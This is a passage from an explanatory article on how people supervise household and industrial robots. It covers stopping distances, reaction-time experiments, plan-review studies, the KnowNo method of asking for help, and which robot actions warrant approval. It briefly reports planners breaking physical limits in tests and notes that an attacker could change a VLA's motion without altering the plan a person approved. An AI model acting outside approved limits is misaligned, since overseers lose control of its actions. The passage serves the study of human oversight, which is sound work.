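Ferrell had used a simple device that could move in two directions and grasp. Black repeated the work at MIT with an arm that had six degrees of freedom, and created a 3.5-second delay by running video tape from one recorder to another placed 26.25 inches away. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay added the most time during final positioning, which needed the greatest precision. Three subjects are very few, but the finding is a problem for approval gates, because a check would be most useful in the last few centimetres before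 the glass touches the rack, when stopping to check also takes the most time.

Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan set out an alternative in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967), which Spenny, Schneider and Deeter (1999) cite in their survey of telerobotics. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and a machine at the site closes the control loop, so the delay affects only the exchange of goals and reports.

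McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, gave operators three automatic routines for a simulated gripper. One grasped and lifted a block, one searched for the hole, and one lowered the block and released it. Operators could not steer while a routine was running, but they could switch it off. The routines reduced the strain of watching more than they reduced completion time, and operators needed more training to use them. Operators tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to stay confident that it was doing what they intended.

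Robots such as Helix 02 and π0.7 divide the work in the same way. However, McCandlish printed his routines as flow charts that an operator could study in advance, and a VLA has no such chart.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

A supervisor who doesn't approve each action can still stop the robot. The distance it covers after the first sign of trouble is

D = v · (t_human + t_system) + v²/(2a),

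where v is its speed, t_human the time the person takes to notice and press the button, t_system the time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. Take a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², with 0.1 seconds for the system and an assumed one second for the person. It travels 1.1 m before braking and 0.25 m while braking, or 1.35 m in all. An automatic stop with the same brakes needs 0.35 m. For the human supervisor to match that, the robot would have to move at about 0.3 m/s.

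For a warehouse robot, Or uses nearly the same formula but adds a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with 0.25 seconds of latency, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If a pallet blocks the sensors' view beyond 0.8 m, the software should refuse the movement, however confident the model is. The 0.25 seconds covers only perception and control. Adding one second for human reaction would raise the required distance to 2.15 m.

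Real machines may need more distance to stop than these examples allow. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for a legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and possibly longer on slopes.

Robot safety standards also count the person's movement. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people, sets a minimum separation distance. For constant speeds it is

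S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z,

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the system's reaction time, T_s its stopping time and B its braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them, and Z for errors in measuring both positions. With the figures from the first example and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the first three terms come to 1.31 m. That assumes an automatic sensor. If the robot had to wait one second for a supervisor to react, the distance would grow to 3.91 m, more than many kitchens can offer.

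### Could the robot just slow down?

All these distances and queues depend on the robot's pace, so one solution is to slow the robot or pause it until someone answers. This works for a fixed arm at rest, because nothing moves while the reviewer thinks. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power can usually make such an arm safe. The tests with almost stationary targets also suggest that a pause does little harm if the scene doesn't change.

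With five-second approvals, the dishwasher robot works at 44% of its normal speed. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe the same tradeoff in navigation, where a slower robot can run longer without attention but is less useful if its job is to reach a target quickly. They add that slowness might matter little if the job were to study the rocks and trees along the way. It could also be acceptable for many household chores, as long as nobody is waiting for them to be finished.

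Pausing works less well when something else keeps moving. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, an arm had to drop a package into a moving basket. Pauses of 200 milliseconds between chunks cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and it fell behind the basket. It succeeded in 48.5% of attempts, against 81.5% when it kept moving during the same computing delay. The models were trained only on stationary scenes, so a model trained to chase moving objects might do better. The same problem arises in cooking. If a robot stops stirring a pan to ask a question, the burner keeps heating the food, and if it freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing.

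For a walking robot, holding still can itself be dangerous. Machine Design warns that the fall after a power cut can be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. The article comes from a vendor, but standards bodies have the same concern. According to MIT Technology Review, a humanoid study group at the engineering association IEEE ranks physical stability as the main safety problem. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft covers only industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a kitchen.

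A humanoid can still pause more safely by finishing its step and standing with both feet on the floor. That takes time, and the balancing layer has to keep running throughout. If the robot is carrying dishes, it also needs a safe way to hold them while it waits.

Stopping a robot can also prolong harm, for example if it has closed its hand on someone's wrist. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics points out that mobile warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding people and stopping when someone comes close, whereas humanoids are useful because they touch things.

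Designers therefore have to identify a safe waiting position before they add an approval gate. The best times to ask for approval are before the robot lights the burner, lifts the pan or takes its first step with the glasses. Refusing every unanswered request, as Besanson recommends, is safe at those times. Once the robot is carrying hot oil across the room, it also needs a prepared way to put the pan down.

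### One person and several robots

If a robot seldom needs attention, one person could supervise several. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out, and calculate it as

FO = (NT + IE) / IE,

where NT is the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and IE the interaction effort, treated here as the time the person spends on it each round. The result is the queue condition again, for robots that wait their turn. Each robot needs IE seconds out of every NT + IE, and the supervisor's time runs out when those shares add up to one.

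The dishwasher robot performs one action in about 3.9 seconds. If a person spends five seconds approving each action, the fan-out is 1.8, so a second robot would spend some of its time waiting. If the person approves only the goal of each four-minute task, the fan-out is 49.

A fan-out of 49 robots per person is hard to believe. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the person takes on more robots. If we assume they add ten seconds per task, the fan-out falls to 17.

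Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were much longer than in actual use, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get past an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

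Even an accurate fan-out describes only the average load. If two robots moving at 1 m/s need stopping at the same moment and the supervisor spends five seconds on the first, the second travels another five metres before anyone reacts to it.

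## Laboratory tests of people stopping robots

The stopping distances in the last section assume that a supervisor takes one second to notice trouble and press a button. Laboratory tests suggest that one second is more than enough for someone waiting for a known fault with a hand near the button, but often too short for someone who has other work or has to work out the robot's goal. Most of the tests date from the 1980s and used industrial arms that repeated a fixed program. The few recent tests include ones with a humanoid, a simulated vehicle and a robot directed by a language model.

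### Unexpected movements of industrial arms

To program an industrial arm, a technician stood within its reach and held a teach pendant, a control box with a stop button. An American standard limited the arm's slow mode to 25 cm a second. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, called that figure arbitrary and proposed a model for finding a better one. They divided the time from the start of a dangerous movement to the press of the button into three parts:

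T = T_p + T_d + T_m.

T_p is the time the person takes to perceive the movement, typically 50 to 200 milliseconds (ms). It grows if the arm is hard to see against its background or the person is busy. T_d is the time to decide whether to press. T_m is the time to move the hand, which they take from Fitts's law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

T_m = I_m · log₂(D/S + 0.5),

where D is the distance from the hand to the button, S the size of the button and I_m a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. A hand 20 cm from a 2.5 cm button needs between 0.22 and 0.37 seconds. Someone who keeps a hand beside the button saves most of that.

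In a pilot experiment, nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target and back, and hit a button if it went too far. In each trial, the arm made 20 to 30 of these movements and overran the target on three of them, chosen at random. At 15 cm a second, the men took about 400 ms to react and the arm travelled 6 cm too far. At 45 cm a second, they took about 250 ms and it travelled 10.9 cm too far. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because the men noticed fast movements sooner, so slowing a robot down reduces the overrun by proportionally less than it reduces the speed.

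Helix 02's 200 Hz layer would issue 50 sets of joint targets during even the quickest of these reactions. The test conditions were also very easy, since the men had practised, they knew exactly where the arm should stop, and at least one movement in ten was a fault. Helander and colleagues don't report whether anyone missed a fault.

People react more slowly when the movement surprises them. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, describe a Japanese experiment in which eleven people held down a pendant button to make a robot rise, but it came towards them instead. They only had to let go of the button, which took them 0.53 seconds on average. Slow reactions matter more than the average for choosing a safe speed. Two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds, and an arm moving at 14 cm a second travels 19.8 cm in that time.

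The same report describes a test in which people stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 14 cm a second, the median distance they chose was 1.3 cm. In the American pilot, an arm moving at almost the same speed ran on for 6 cm before anyone stopped it, so the arm would have touched many of these people before they could react. Helander and Karwan caution that the participants were students in a university laboratory and may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe.

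Reaching for the stop button on a hand-held pendant accounts for little of the delay in stopping a robot. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two button sizes in ten positions with twelve men aged 21 to 30. Each man rested three fingers on a touch pad while a robot arm repeated a task, and pressed the stop button when the arm moved erratically. Average times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on its left side. These times cover only the hand movement, not noticing the problem or deciding to act, because the timer started when the fingers left the pad. Collins had also told the men that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned often, and each had practised 20 stops.

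The stopping-distance formula counts the robot's delay separately from the person's. The robot's delay can be long if it is still learning. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), four people pressed a button to stop a robot arm just before it crushed an egg. With a standard learning algorithm, the stop lagged behind the press by roughly the duration of one learning update plus any added delay. An algorithm designed to react sooner removed most of the lag. A VLA-driven robot would have the same problem if its stop signal had to wait for the model to finish a chunk, which is a good reason to have the button bypass the model.

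### Missed faults and reluctance to press

Technicians did other work besides watching for faults, and *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the real problem might be whether a person absorbed in programming notices an unexpected movement at all. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (1988) tested nine men aged 20 to 30 as they watched a robot arm at several slow speeds. The experimenters recorded how far the arm overran and how often a man failed to respond when he should have. They also varied the arm's contrast and the cost attached to the decision.

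In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) had five students and four industrial workers watch a robot while doing a second task. The more attention the second task demanded, the further the robot moved before they stopped it. It also moved further when it was going faster, when the fault began at the edge of the person's view and when the light was very dim (10 lux), though differences in light above 100 lux had no effect. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm a second instead of 25. The owner of a kitchen robot is likely to be busy with another job and to see the robot off to one side, both of which would make it harder to stop the robot quickly.

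None of this covers the hardest case for a supervisor, a robot that almost never fails. Helander and Karwan's model gives a reason to expect more misses there, even from a watcher who is wide awake. It borrows from signal detection theory, which treats each movement as ambiguous evidence. The best policy is to press only when what one sees is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one, with

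β = g · (1 − p)/p.

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the stakes of decisions about safe movements relative to those about dangerous ones. As dangerous movements become rarer, β rises and the person waits for stronger evidence.

The model predicts that a person catches 95% of faults if 12% of movements are faults, about the rate in the pilot, but that the same person catches 49% if one movement in a thousand is a fault. This assumes that missing a fault matters ten times as much as a needless stop (g = 0.1), and that the person can tell dangerous movements from safe ones quite well (a sensitivity of 3 on the theory's usual scale). Helander and Karwan note that people usually adjust their threshold less than the ideal policy requires, which would make the drop smaller. But the model leaves out boredom and tiredness, which make people catch fewer faults as a long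 watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

People may hesitate to stop a robot for social reasons as well as financial ones. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can make operators too slow to press the stop button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes social pressure in workshops where a dancer moved with a robot arm while a second person watched with a hand over a red button. When the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, the watcher pressed the button and said "sorry". She said later that she had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was having a great time, and that for a moment she thought she hadn't pressed the button properly. This is one person's account, but she hesitated over whether stopping was polite even though she had a clear view and no other task.

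People also stop robots that are working correctly. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18 m tall humanoid walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, and they clicked a mouse when it reached the limit of what felt comfortable. When its arms reached 45 cm forward, they stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms hung down, so its hands ended up roughly 10 cm closer to them than its body had been with its arms down. About four people in five would let the robot come to between 0.88 and 1.47 m, depending on the position of its arms. The robot never malfunctioned, so the test doesn't show how fast people detect a fault in a humanoid. It does suggest that people would often press a household robot's stop button for reasons unrelated to faults.

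Reactions can be far slower outside the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors in everyday settings, found that people reacted to nearly 98% of the errors, with an average reaction time of 18.81 seconds and a standard deviation of 36.56. This is not a stopping time, because a remark such as "Oh no" could count as a reaction. People's behavior after several errors is more worrying for a supervisor's role. Someone physically stepped in to help the robot in 69% of those interactions, and someone disengaged in 46%, for instance by looking at a phone or walking away.

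### Supervisors who give the robot time

A person who supervises a robot from a distance has to decide whether it is in trouble or only slow. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this decision with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five with substantial experience. Each watched a simulated tracked vehicle explore four tunnels. It eventually got stuck in three of them, and in the other it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Until they intervened, they all saw the same recorded run.

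Novices stepped in earliest, usually because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. The other two groups gave the robot longer to recover. One participant of intermediate skill reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Jiang and colleagues allowed a similar delay in their measure, setting the reference point for a timely intervention at ten seconds after the robot became stuck.

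In this task, more patient participants got better results. The robot explored more ground after intermediate and experienced participants intervened than it did alone, but it did no better after novices intervened. In the tunnel where it turned back, it did best without help. Novices were still about as confident as experienced participants, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly.

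The difference in timing is less certain than it looks, because the experienced group had only five people and the statistical test seems to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person. The result is still plausible, since people who know that a robot often recovers have a reason to wait. Waiting in a tunnel delays exploration by a few seconds, but a supervisor with the same habit in a kitchen could wait ten seconds while a gripper stayed closed on someone's hand.

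### Seeing a wrong movement and judging a wrong choice

People in the 1987 pilot could press a stop within half a second because they had watched the same movement many times, a fault meant the robot had passed a fixed point, and the only possible response was to press the button. Someone judging a proposed action has none of this preparation. Reading "pick up the glass" takes about a second, and the reviewer still has to work out which glass the phrase refers to and imagine what could go wrong on the way to the rack.

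The drawback of the fast response is that the person can react only to what is already visible. If the robot squeezes the glass too hard, the first sign may be the crack. The signs are also harder to interpret in robots that run on VLAs, because these robots do not repeat a fixed path. A sudden change of direction might be a fault or the robot correcting a bad grasp, and the quickest way to find out is to watch a little longer.

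The old experiments offer little guidance on human review of robots driven by language models. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of human performance around robots. The American tests of the 1980s had nine or twelve subjects each, and the robots in them had no goals that people could misunderstand.

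One recent experiment did use a robot controlled by a language model. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to give a two-armed robot with a humanoid upper body spoken instructions, such as to put a can on a red plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers had secretly prompted the model to misunderstand certain words, so in two out of three trials the robot took the wrong object or chose the wrong plate, while moving normally. When it went for the wrong object, people stopped it after 5.5 seconds on average. This time appears to be measured from the start of the robot's action, so part of it passed before any mistake was visible. Even so, the average is closer to the length of a whole household action than to the reaction times in the 1987 pilot.

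The robot had a screen for a face, with eyes that looked at the object or place it was about to use. In half of the trials, the eyes also showed a small mirror image of that object or place. People stopped the wrong-object errors after 4.7 seconds on average in these trials, nearly a second sooner than without the images, although nobody had told them what the eyes were for. When the robot heard the command to stop, it put down whatever it was holding before halting.

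## Experiments on asking for approval before the robot moves

People who watched a robot go for the wrong object took about five seconds to stop it. If the robot had first stated which object it meant to take, they could have corrected it before it moved. In some experiments on asking for approval, a person reviews the whole plan in advance, while in others the robot works alone until it is unsure and then asks.

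### Reviewing a plan in simulation

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets people without robotics training check a plan for two tabletop arms. A camera locates the real objects, and software copies them into a physics simulation. The user types a request, such as "put everything on the table into a box", and the language model GPT-5.1 turns it into a list of steps. Each high-level step expands into smaller ones. For example, "pick and place" consists of two movements, closing the gripper, four more movements, opening the gripper and a final movement away.

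The user can play the plan in simulation, all at once or step by step. To change the plan, the user rewords the request, adds or reorders steps, or types in a new position. The simulation includes physics, so the user also sees what happens to objects, such as whether a bowl released at the edge of the box drops in or falls outside. The real arms move only after the user sends them the plan.

In the experiment, 35 people each worked on one of three tasks (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up) three times, with up to ten minutes of planning each time. The full version of the interface showed every step and allowed edits, a reduced version showed only the high-level steps, and the most basic version showed no steps. Even with the most basic version, people could watch the simulation and reword their request.

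People felt more in control with the full version than with the basic one, rating their control 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.15. They also found the robot easier to understand. Seeing only the high-level steps made no significant difference to either rating. People revised their plans about seven times on average with the full version and fewer than four times with the basic one, but the number of subtasks the robot completed did not change significantly.

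That is a small gain for nearly twice as many revisions, but the experiment did not test safety. Schroder and colleagues counted whether objects ended up in the right places and did not plant a dangerous step to see who would notice it. All three versions included the simulation, so the comparison cannot show how many errors people caught by watching it.

The extra detail also raised the workload score, from 29.9 with the high-level steps to 37.9 with the full version. When Schroder and colleagues looked at the tasks separately, the rise was significant only for clearing up, the easiest task. The model could also take a minute and a half to write a plan. A person would hardly accept that delay before every four-minute dishwasher run, though it might be worthwhile for a factory task the robot will repeat for weeks.

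### Bad plans that people trusted and good plans that they spoiled

A larger experiment, which used a software agent instead of a robot, shows more clearly what happens when the plan is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the plans, three of which were correct and three flawed. One group could not change the plan or its execution. A second could edit the plan, a third could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, and a fourth could do both.

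| Task | Plan | No involvement | Editing the plan | Checking each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
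| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The percentages are the shares of participants whose task ended with a correct result. The averages do not differ significantly, but the percentages for some individual tasks do.

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange. The plan put two transactions into one step, and because the agent performed only one action per step, it always dropped one of them. Splitting the step would have solved the problem, but few people managed to do this, even though the tutorial had explained the rule. Checking each action helped with the trip, where the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed that mistake, because the agent made it only when carrying out the plan.

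Editing also made good plans worse. Among people who could edit the plan but not check the actions, success at changing the alarm fell from 95% to 75%, and the average quality of all three correct plans fell. If people could only have approved or rejected plans, they could not have made the good ones worse, but the flawed currency plan would have gone ahead unchanged unless they noticed the flaw and rejected it.

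Participants mostly did not recognise flawed plans. In the two groups that could not edit the currency plan, between 80% and 89% of people trusted it to produce the right result, although it never did. They trusted the correct plans only slightly more, at rates between 81% and 97%. He and colleagues suggest that plausible wording misled people. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, however, because the agent usually completed the credit card repayment despite an error in its plan.

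Current language models write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so reviewers have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones may be no easier to catch. Helander and Karwan's model of people watching robot arms predicts more misses when faults are rare, and a reviewer who has approved fifty good plans may well approve the next one even if it has an error.

Software could check a plan again after a person edits it. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to look for missing, misplaced and redundant steps. It aims to catch plans that look correct but would, for example, have the robot pour water into an upside-down glass. Automatic checks also have limits. In *LEASH* (2026), an automatic gate did clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation.

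### Correcting a robot's plan by speech

People do better when they already know what is wrong. Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, tested a robot that derives a plan from a single video of someone doing a task. Software translates the plan's coordinates into short descriptions of position ("the centre of a plate"), contact ("touching") and rotation (90 degrees). The user asks for changes aloud, a language model rewrites the plan, and the user reads it again.

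Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, had to extend a plan that wiped only the top part of a tray so that it wiped the whole surface. They needed 2.4 requests on average, and all of them ended with a plan that worked. They were only partly satisfied with the results of four of the 24 requests and dissatisfied with three. After those three, they could go back to the previous version and try again.

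The test was small and had no comparison group, and the experimenters had told everyone what the finished plan should achieve. It suggests that ordinary speech is a practical way to correct a robot once a person has found the fault, though the currency plan shows that finding the fault can be hard.

A spoken correction can also introduce a new error. Merlo and colleagues gave the model 20 requests to pour more or less water, and it mishandled three. When asked to leave "a little less space in the glass", it tilted the jug less, which would have left more space. The user therefore has to read the plan again after each change, even one that sounded simple.

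### Force, path and later events

Before the test with ten users, Merlo and colleagues let the robot carry out two uncorrected plans. In the first, the robot was supposed to wipe a tray with a sponge. The plan described two of the sponge's positions as "below", meaning lower than the tray's surface. At the second, deeper position, the arm pressed down with more than 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6 kg object. A person reading the plan could not have told which position would produce the greater force, because both had the same description. The corrected plan kept the sponge at the right height and made the arm more compliant, which lowered the force.

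In the other trial, the robot was supposed to pour water from a jug, but the jug struck the glass. The camera had placed the spout below the rim when it should have been above. Someone reading the plan carefully might have noticed the word "below", but a plan that lists only a few positions doesn't show what the arm will pass as it moves between them.

A simulation such as the one in SHRIMP can show the path if the simulated scene matches the real one. Schroder and colleagues' camera was so sensitive to light that they had to keep adjusting the window blinds during the study. They also manually set the points where the gripper holds each object. An owner may approve a lift after seeing the simulated gripper hold a dry glass reliably, when the real glass is wet.

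Previews are even less reliable for robots that run on VLAs. The SHRIMP arms follow a fixed list of steps and use the same motion software in simulation and reality. A VLA generates its motions from the latest camera images, so a simulated run is only one example of what the robot might do. Because the real motion can differ from the preview, an attacker could also change it without altering the plan that a person approved.

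Approval also cannot cover later events. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, points out that an early error may stay hidden until a later contact with an object reveals it. For example, an owner might approve two sensible steps, placing one glass on a shelf and then another beside it. If the robot stands the first glass slightly too close to the edge, the error has no consequence until the robot pushes the second one in.

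### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Instead of having a person review every action, a robot can ask only when it has a reason to. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely known method for this, called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The paper's example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

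1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, for anything not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability that it assigns to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person can halt the robot if the right option is missing.

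The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example situations for which people have already marked the right answer. For each example i, the software calculates

κ_i = 1 − f(x_i, y_i),

where x_i is the situation, y_i the right answer and f the probability that the model gave to that answer. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right step. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate ε, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

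k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

If we call this score q, the prediction set for a new situation x is

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. For a failure rate of 15%, k is 341. If the 341st score is 0.8, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

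The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds because, if the new situation resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any place in their ranking, so it has at most a 15% chance of landing above position 341. Ren and colleagues choose a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular calibration set they use. For tasks with several steps, they rate each example by the step in which the model had the least confidence in the right answer, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

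### KnowNo's help rate and assumptions

The method came very close to its target on a real robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences. A second test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target success | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food without questions | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
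| Kitchen with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen without questions | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the first test, but the robot needed help in almost every trial. With a simpler rule that added up the model's raw probabilities, the robot asked even more often, in 72% of steps in the food test and 81% of trials in the kitchen test. If the dishwasher robot asked before 58% of its 61 actions, its owner would have to answer about 35 questions, which at five seconds each would add about three minutes to a four-minute task. The robot would probably ask fewer questions during an ordinary chore, since Ren and colleagues deliberately made the test instructions ambiguous.

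In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but finished the task in only 76%. Better questions about the plan could not have reduced that difference, because those failures happened when the robot physically carried out the plan.

The guarantee requires that new situations come from the same mix as the calibration examples, that the model receives a correct description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers, so their experiments did not test how well a distracted owner would do. An owner who is on the phone when the microwave question comes up could tap the wrong answer, and the robot would then put the metal bowl inside.

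The model's confidence need not be accurate, because a poor model only makes the robot ask more questions. When GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM-2L, the help rate in the kitchen tasks rose from 67% to 86%, and the plans still met the target.

The larger safety problem is that the guarantee is an average over all situations and treats all mistakes alike. A robot could meet an 85% target while getting a rare but dangerous instruction wrong every time, and putting a doughnut in the wrong place counts as much as starting a fire. A stricter target also needs more data: for one failure in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999 examples, because with fewer there is no score at position k and the robot would have to ask every time. Labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours, so a company could feasibly label a thousand, though the examples would also have to match the customer's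 kitchen.

### Newer triggers and Google's benchmark

More recent work distinguishes uncertain actions from dangerous ones. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a small model to sort each action of a software agent into one of three groups: execute, ask or refuse. The paper criticizes guards that label actions only as safe or unsafe, because those labels don't separate actions that need a person's decision from actions that nobody should allow. A robot would benefit from the same distinction. If it is told to "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are several bowls, it should ask which one, but if the only bowl is metal, it should refuse.

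All these triggers work before an action starts. Uncertainty can also arise during the motion, such as when a glass begins to slip. A VLA has no lettered options to compare, but software could have it produce several action chunks from the same image and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues consider uncertainty-triggered intervention an immature part of the field. Even with a good trigger, a robot holding a slipping glass would have to respond automatically first and could ask only after putting the glass down.

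Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that Google released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether Google's planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the benchmark also covers monitoring of the robot's surroundings.

Neither Parada's announcement nor Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), gives ASIMOV-Agentic scores. The card refers readers to a separate safety report. A designer of approval gates would need more than an overall score, because they need to know both how often the planner fails to ask when it should and how often it asks unnecessarily. A planner that asked about every action would never miss a necessary request, but it would ask too often to be useful in a kitchen.

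The planners' judgement calls for some caution. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model in an earlier Google test broke physical limits in at least 30% of cases when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the camera image together. Those models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and Google reports that its newest planner follows such limits better. *ARC* also notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour and does not establish what a given robot may do at a given site. For example, the hospital must decide whether a delivery robot may open the pharmacy door.

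### Which actions should wait for a yes

A fixed gate makes the robot ask every time, however confident its model is. Four tests help to decide where one belongs.

Whether to ask for approval before an action depends first on whether the robot can wait safely for the answer. The action should also be rare, because approving many requests, most of them harmless, can cause people to pay less attention to them, which is called confirmation fatigue.

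The third test is whether the harm would be hard to undo. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies a similar principle to software agents with unclear instructions. It bases 40% of the score, the largest share, on whether the agent changes nothing until it has resolved the ambiguity, and another 20% on whether it only inspects, and stays within its assigned scope. A robot following this principle would look into the cupboard without asking but ask before taking anything out.

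Finally, the person must be able to see what makes the action dangerous. If the screen doesn't show it, as with grip force, even the risk of severe harm doesn't justify a prompt.

| Action | Can the robot wait safely? | Is it rare? | Is the harm hard to undo? | Can the person see what matters? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, with a camera view | Ask every time |
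| Handing over medicine | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only with name, dose and recipient | Ask someone who can check |
| Starting a stove | Yes, before lighting it | Yes | Yes, if there is a fire | At the start, but not later | Ask, and add an automatic shut-off |
| Grasping a cup | Usually | No | Seldom | No, not the grip force | Ask only if the choice of cup is unclear |
| Correcting balance | No | No | Often | No | Never ask |

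Unlocking a front door is the best candidate for prior approval. The robot can wait in the hall for a minute, few homes have more than a handful of visitors a day, and a picture from the door camera shows the owner most of what they need to decide. Approving each unlock is a poor fit for a hospital supply robot that passes through a locked door every few minutes. A supervisor could instead approve a list of doors at the start of the shift, and the robot would ask only about doors that aren't on it.

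Medicine usually passes the first three tests, though a person who needs an inhaler can't wait for a relative to answer the phone. The fourth test is harder because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a photograph of two white tablets. The prompt also has to show the name on the package, the dose, the time of the last dose and the person who will receive it. The patient may be the wrong person to ask, especially if they have the robot's help because they get confused about the tablets. Google DeepMind goes further and tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, giving healthcare as the first example.

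Before the robot lights the stove, a picture can show a towel beside the burner or an empty pan, but not that the soup will boil over in twenty minutes, after the owner has left the room. The approval should therefore cover a particular pan for a limited time, and the burner should switch off automatically if nobody renews the approval.

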